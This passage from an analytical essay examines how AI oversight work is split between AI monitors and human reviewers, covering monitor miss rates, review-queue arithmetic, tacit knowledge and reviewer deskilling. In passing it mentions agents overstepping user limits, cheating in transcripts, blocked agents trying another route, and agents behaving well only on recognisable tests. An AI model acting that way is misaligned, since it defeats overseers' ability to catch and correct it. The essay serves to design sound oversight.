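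Designers can improve some of the answers before they automate anything. They can ask users to state what a coding agent may touch, so that those limits are on record. They can plant problems to supply feedback where the job provides none, and keep backups so that more mistakes are reversible. Shared blind spots are the hardest to fix because they are hard to see. Claude Fable 5.2 approved of another company's model offering airtime without permission, and people usually take agreement between two models as a good sign.

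### Does "tacit" mean "cannot be automated"?

None of the six questions is about whether the knowledge is tacit. This may seem odd, since people often argue that if experts can't say how they judge something, nobody can write down the rules, so no machine can do it. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) use a mild version of this idea in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*. They divided the tasks of nearly 900 occupations into 99,157 pieces and had language models rate each one. One rating covered whether people keep the advantage because the work requires physical presence, interpersonal trust, institutional or legal authority, or "tacit expert judgment".

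Trust and authority depend on who does the work, so a more capable model doesn't automatically acquire them. The reason based on tacit judgment is different because it depends on what AI can't do well, which changes as models improve.

The argument was sound for programs written by hand, because a programmer has to state a rule before coding it. A learning system can pick up patterns from examples, even patterns that nobody has stated. Experimental research is a good test of this, because researchers learn through years of practice which experiments are worth running and could hardly write it all down.

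*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test only proposed experiments and drew conclusions from the results. A second model, the same in every run, wrote the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, including a limit of 40 hours of computing on a single AI chip. At least two experts worked on each problem, and their best attempt became the standard.

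The main measure compares how much computing each side needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed less than half the experts' computing time. It refused to attempt one of the eight problems. The plausible range for the multiplier is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but all of it is above 1. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

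This is strong evidence against the argument from tacit knowledge. The best reply is that these problems came with trustworthy scores. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that were easy to verify, and after each experiment the model learned how well its solution had done. On four of the problems, they withheld the scoring method from two older Claude models. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. Four problems are too few to rule out chance, and the comparison is harsh on the models because the experts still had their scores.

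Without scores, both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled its guess at the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and the resulting tests often predicted the real score poorly. A learner whose measure of success is unreliable can work hard at the wrong thing, as the typhoid doctor did.

The experts were still better at deciding whether a result means anything, a skill that overseers need. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation.

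So the conclusion drawn from tacit knowledge should be narrower. AI can learn an unstated skill if it has reliable examples of good judgment or reliable information about outcomes, much as people need valid cues and feedback before we can trust their intuition. Examples from experts are enough only if the experts are usually right. When the task is to find a model's hidden goals, reliable information about outcomes exists only where researchers planted the goal.

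The argument also fails in the other direction, because knowledge that is easy to state can be hard to hand over. "Don't delete my colleague's files" is a very explicit rule, but the monitor approved the deletion because nobody had told it the rule or whose files they were.

Tacit knowledge still matters for planning a handover, because designers can't test whether an AI system uses a cue they have never heard of, such as the forecaster's count of visible floors.

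### Sorting the work

A whole job is too big a unit for deciding what to hand to AI and what to keep, because the parts of each job have very different answers to the six questions. Parasuraman and colleagues' four functions divide a job in a similar way, but the parts below are narrower.

| Part of the work | Who should do it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching transcripts for error messages, early stops and step counts | AI | The cues are in the record, and anyone can check a result |
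| Blocking commands that are dangerous in themselves | AI | People miss most of them in practice |
| Checking facts against a tested rubric | AI | An inexpensive judge matched the reviewers' consensus on 97.8% of checks |
| Running variants of an attack or test conversation | AI | Volume matters, and a failed attempt costs little |
| Deciding whether an action fits the user's request | AI with a person behind it | The user may have limits that nobody wrote down |
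| Finding cheating and broken tools in transcripts | AI with a person behind it | Judges miss many cases and raise false alarms |
| Deciding whether a disputed reply is harmful | AI with a person behind it | Judges handle most replies well but disagree about a difficult few |
| Following up evidence of a hidden goal | AI with a person behind it | Agents find good evidence and then misread it |
| Setting an agent's limits and approving its plan | People | Only the user knows what they want |
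| Choosing which harms and criteria matter | People | There is no answer key |
| Supplying the answers that test an AI checker | People | An AI's answers could hide a shared blind spot |
| Deciding whether a model is safe to release | People | Feedback may come too late to undo a mistake |

People should keep some of these parts even as models improve, for example when the work depends on limits that only the user knows. Other parts stay with people for lack of evidence. Agents might already be able to judge whether a whole audit clears a model, but nobody has shown that they can, and a wrong answer could do serious harm. Good results on planted cases would be a reason to move that part up the table.

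Responsibility is another reason to keep the release decision with people. In a talk that Langer and colleagues summarise, Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz argue that overseers can be effective only if they are morally responsible for the outcome, which requires control over the system and knowledge of the situation. A manager who signs off a model because an AI judge approved it, and who cannot question the judge, has neither. People who make the release decision therefore need time and access.

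Keeping a task with people is pointless if they don't do it. For most permission prompts, the choice is between an imperfect AI monitor and a person who isn't paying much attention. A team that reads every command carefully has more reason to keep reviewing them itself.

### What a person behind the monitor can see

Gaube and colleagues describe three ways in which a person can make an AI system safer, each harder than the last. The person can take over when the system fails, notice and correct its errors, or work with it so well that the two together do better than either alone. Probably the most common arrangement, a queue in which the AI flags suspicious cases and a person reviews the flags, can do much less than it seems to.

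Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. A monitor checks every action, blocks the ones it flags and sends them to a reviewer, who can release them. It performs as Anthropic's monitor did in March 2026, missing 17% of dangerous actions and flagging 0.4% of safe ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 400 | about 99,500 | 99,900 |
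| Total | about 483 | about 99,517 | 100,000 |

Reviewing the 483 flags in the queue at 30 seconds each takes about four hours, while reading all 100,000 actions at that pace would take more than 800. About one flag in six is real, which is often enough to keep a reviewer's attention.

But the reviewer never sees the 17 dangerous actions that the monitor missed, so reviewing the flags carefully can't reduce that number. The reviewer helps by releasing the 400 harmless actions, and makes things worse by mistakenly releasing any dangerous ones. In Yan's experiment, people who saw every action approved 40% of the oversteps. A reviewer who did the same here would release about 33 of the 83 dangerous actions the monitor flagged. In total, about 50 dangerous actions would go through, compared with 17 if the monitor's blocks had stood.

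The example depends on several assumptions:

- The monitor's miss rate is 17%. The test behind this figure was small, so the number of unseen dangerous actions could plausibly be anywhere from about nine to 30.
- The cases are of ordinary difficulty. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test that deliberately placed things the agent could touch next to similar things it couldn't. The monitor missed 115 of 142 actions that went too far (81%) and blocked 20% of the legitimate ones. At those rates, the reviewer would face nearly 20,000 flags, only 19 of them real.
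- One action in 1,000 is dangerous. If it were one in 10,000, the queue would contain about 408 flags and only eight would be real, so a reviewer would more easily slip into releasing everything.
- The reviewer judges every flag correctly, for the count of 17 to be the final one. This is optimistic, given the signs of approval fatigue among Anthropic's testers.
- A blocked agent stops. In practice it usually tries another route, which gives the monitor another chance to make a mistake.

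A second monitor with the same miss rate would catch about 14 of the 17 cases the first one missed if their mistakes were independent, but none if both monitors missed the same cases.

The only way for the reviewer to find the missed actions is to look at some that the monitor didn't flag. If *n* of the 99,517 unflagged actions go to the reviewer at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 17 is roughly:

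1 − (1 − *n* / 99,517)¹⁷

For 1,000 actions, this is only 16%. A 95% chance would require about 16,000.

The reviewer can do much better by sampling mainly from the actions that the first stage of Claude Code's monitor flagged and the second allowed. The first stage is fast and flags far more than the second. At the rates Anthropic measured for each stage, this group would contain about 8,100 actions, including roughly ten of the 17. The other seven would be among the more than 91,000 actions that the first stage didn't flag. A random sample of about 2,100 from the smaller group has a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten. The reviewer would still need to sample a few from the larger group, because neither stage flagged those actions.

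The TasteVal study used a review queue. An auditor running on Claude Opus 5.5 looked for cheating in every run, and people checked everything it flagged. It flagged none of the final submissions from the newest models. That is reassuring, but checking flags can only correct false alarms, not find cheating the auditor missed. Opus 5.5 was also one of the models the auditor cleared, so the two could have overlooked the same things.

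### What happens to the people who remain

A person who backs up an AI system also has to stay good at the job. Bainbridge (1983) explained why this is difficult in *Ironies of Automation*, which was about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automated what they could and left people an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. People also had to watch the automatic system and take over if it failed.

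Skills fade without use, so even an experienced operator may be out of practice after months of only watching. The operator also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly can't do this, and a reviewer who opens a single flag from the middle of a long agent run is in a similar position.

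Watching is hard too. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, it is also unclear how a person could tell which of its decisions are wrong.

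The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand. Bainbridge warned that later operators would lack the skills that came from doing so. The same could happen to AI evaluators, who learn what normal transcripts look like by reading many of them. Dominski and colleagues note a prediction by other economists that AI will affect newcomers first, because it can do the tasks they learn on. They found that the number of American workers under 30 fell in occupations where AI's capabilities had grown most. The fall was mainly in office and customer service jobs, so it is weak evidence about future overseers.

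Bainbridge's argument is persuasive, but it is mostly reasoning from experience. The closest recent measurement comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors, with an average of almost 28 years in medicine, at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the following three months, the tool was on or off depending on the date, and the doctors found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it.

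This looks like a loss of skill, but there could be other explanations. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that busier doctors may have been more tired or rushed. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose real skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

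Two other results in the study support this caution. With the tool switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the original 28.4%. Either the loss of skill outweighed the tool's help, or something about the patients or the workload had changed. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. However, the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex.

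A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after it was gone. The trial counted polyps of at least five millimetres instead of adenomas, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

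| Share of colonoscopies with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but this gain disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as big as the Polish one.

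The two studies also differ in that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be greater while doctors are still using AI on some days, and may fade after they stop. If so, the Polish study is the better guide for AI oversight, where people will work with AI on most days and without it when it fails. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence that doctors lose skill this way only in the Polish study.

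Some loss of skill may be acceptable. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who practise one part of a task less may put their attention to better use elsewhere, such as on exposing the whole surface of the bowel. Developers who stop reading single commands may similarly get better at judging plans. The loss becomes dangerous only if someone still relies on the old skill. Budzyń and two co-authors, replying to this letter and others, described their study as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions.

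van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well people do with it and without it. Bainbridge likewise suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. For overseers, this could mean judging a few cases each week before seeing the AI's verdict. If some of those are cases that the AI didn't flag, the same hours of work keep up the overseers' skill and help to measure the AI's miss rate.

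### A study before the handover

A company could answer most of the six questions for its own work before it hands anything over. The full sequence would be excessive for finding error messages, where a few days of comparison should be enough. It is worthwhile for a job like detecting cheating in transcripts, where a failure could go unnoticed for months.

1. Incident interviews. An interviewer takes several reviewers back through real transcripts, message by message. The incidents should include cheating that they caught, honest runs that they suspected and cheating that they missed, as in Militello's study of nurses. Several reviewers are necessary because each will leave things out. The result is an inventory of cues, with a note of which ones the AI judge would be able to see.

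2. Replay with cues removed. Reviewers judge other old cases in which the researchers have hidden or changed one cue, such as the number of steps or the agent's written reasoning. If their verdicts stay the same, they probably don't rely on that cue, whatever they said in the interview. If their accuracy collapses without something that the AI can't see, the company has to add it to the record or leave that part of the job with people.

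3. The AI and people on the same blind cases. Both judge cases with known answers, many of them planted, and neither sees the other's verdicts. The set needs plenty of real problems. With 100 of them, a measured miss rate of 17% could still mean anything from about 11% to 26%. The researchers should count which problems both sides missed, because two checkers who miss different things are worth combining. People should write the planted problems, since a model might leave out the kinds that it can't recognise.

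4. A trial in parallel. The reviewers carry on as before while the AI runs silently on the same new transcripts. Afterwards, somebody investigates each disagreement and a sample of the cases where both found nothing. The AI should work only from evidence that existed before a reviewer acted. Otherwise it could depend on human suspicion without anyone noticing, as the first Epic sepsis model did. This is also the last chance to find out how well the reviewers do when they are still in full practice.

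5. Continuing samples of unflagged cases. After the handover, people keep judging some transcripts that the AI passed, without seeing its verdict. Some should come from the cases it found hardest and some from all the rest. Planted problems help here too, but reviewers need to know that they exist and learn afterwards which ones they were. Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially makes it fail more often.

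Before the trial, the company should decide what miss rate would make it return the job to human reviewers, because once those reviewers have moved to other work, everyone will have reasons to explain away a bad result. It should also repeat the third step whenever it changes the AI judge or the agents the judge checks, since a judge tuned on older models can be far too lenient with newer ones, as happened with the Remote Labor Index's judge.

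Even this sequence can underestimate the miss rate, because an agent that recognises planted cases as tests could behave well on them and differently in ordinary use. Samples from real work help because the agent has less reason to suspect a test, but they still depend on a person being able to recognise the problem.
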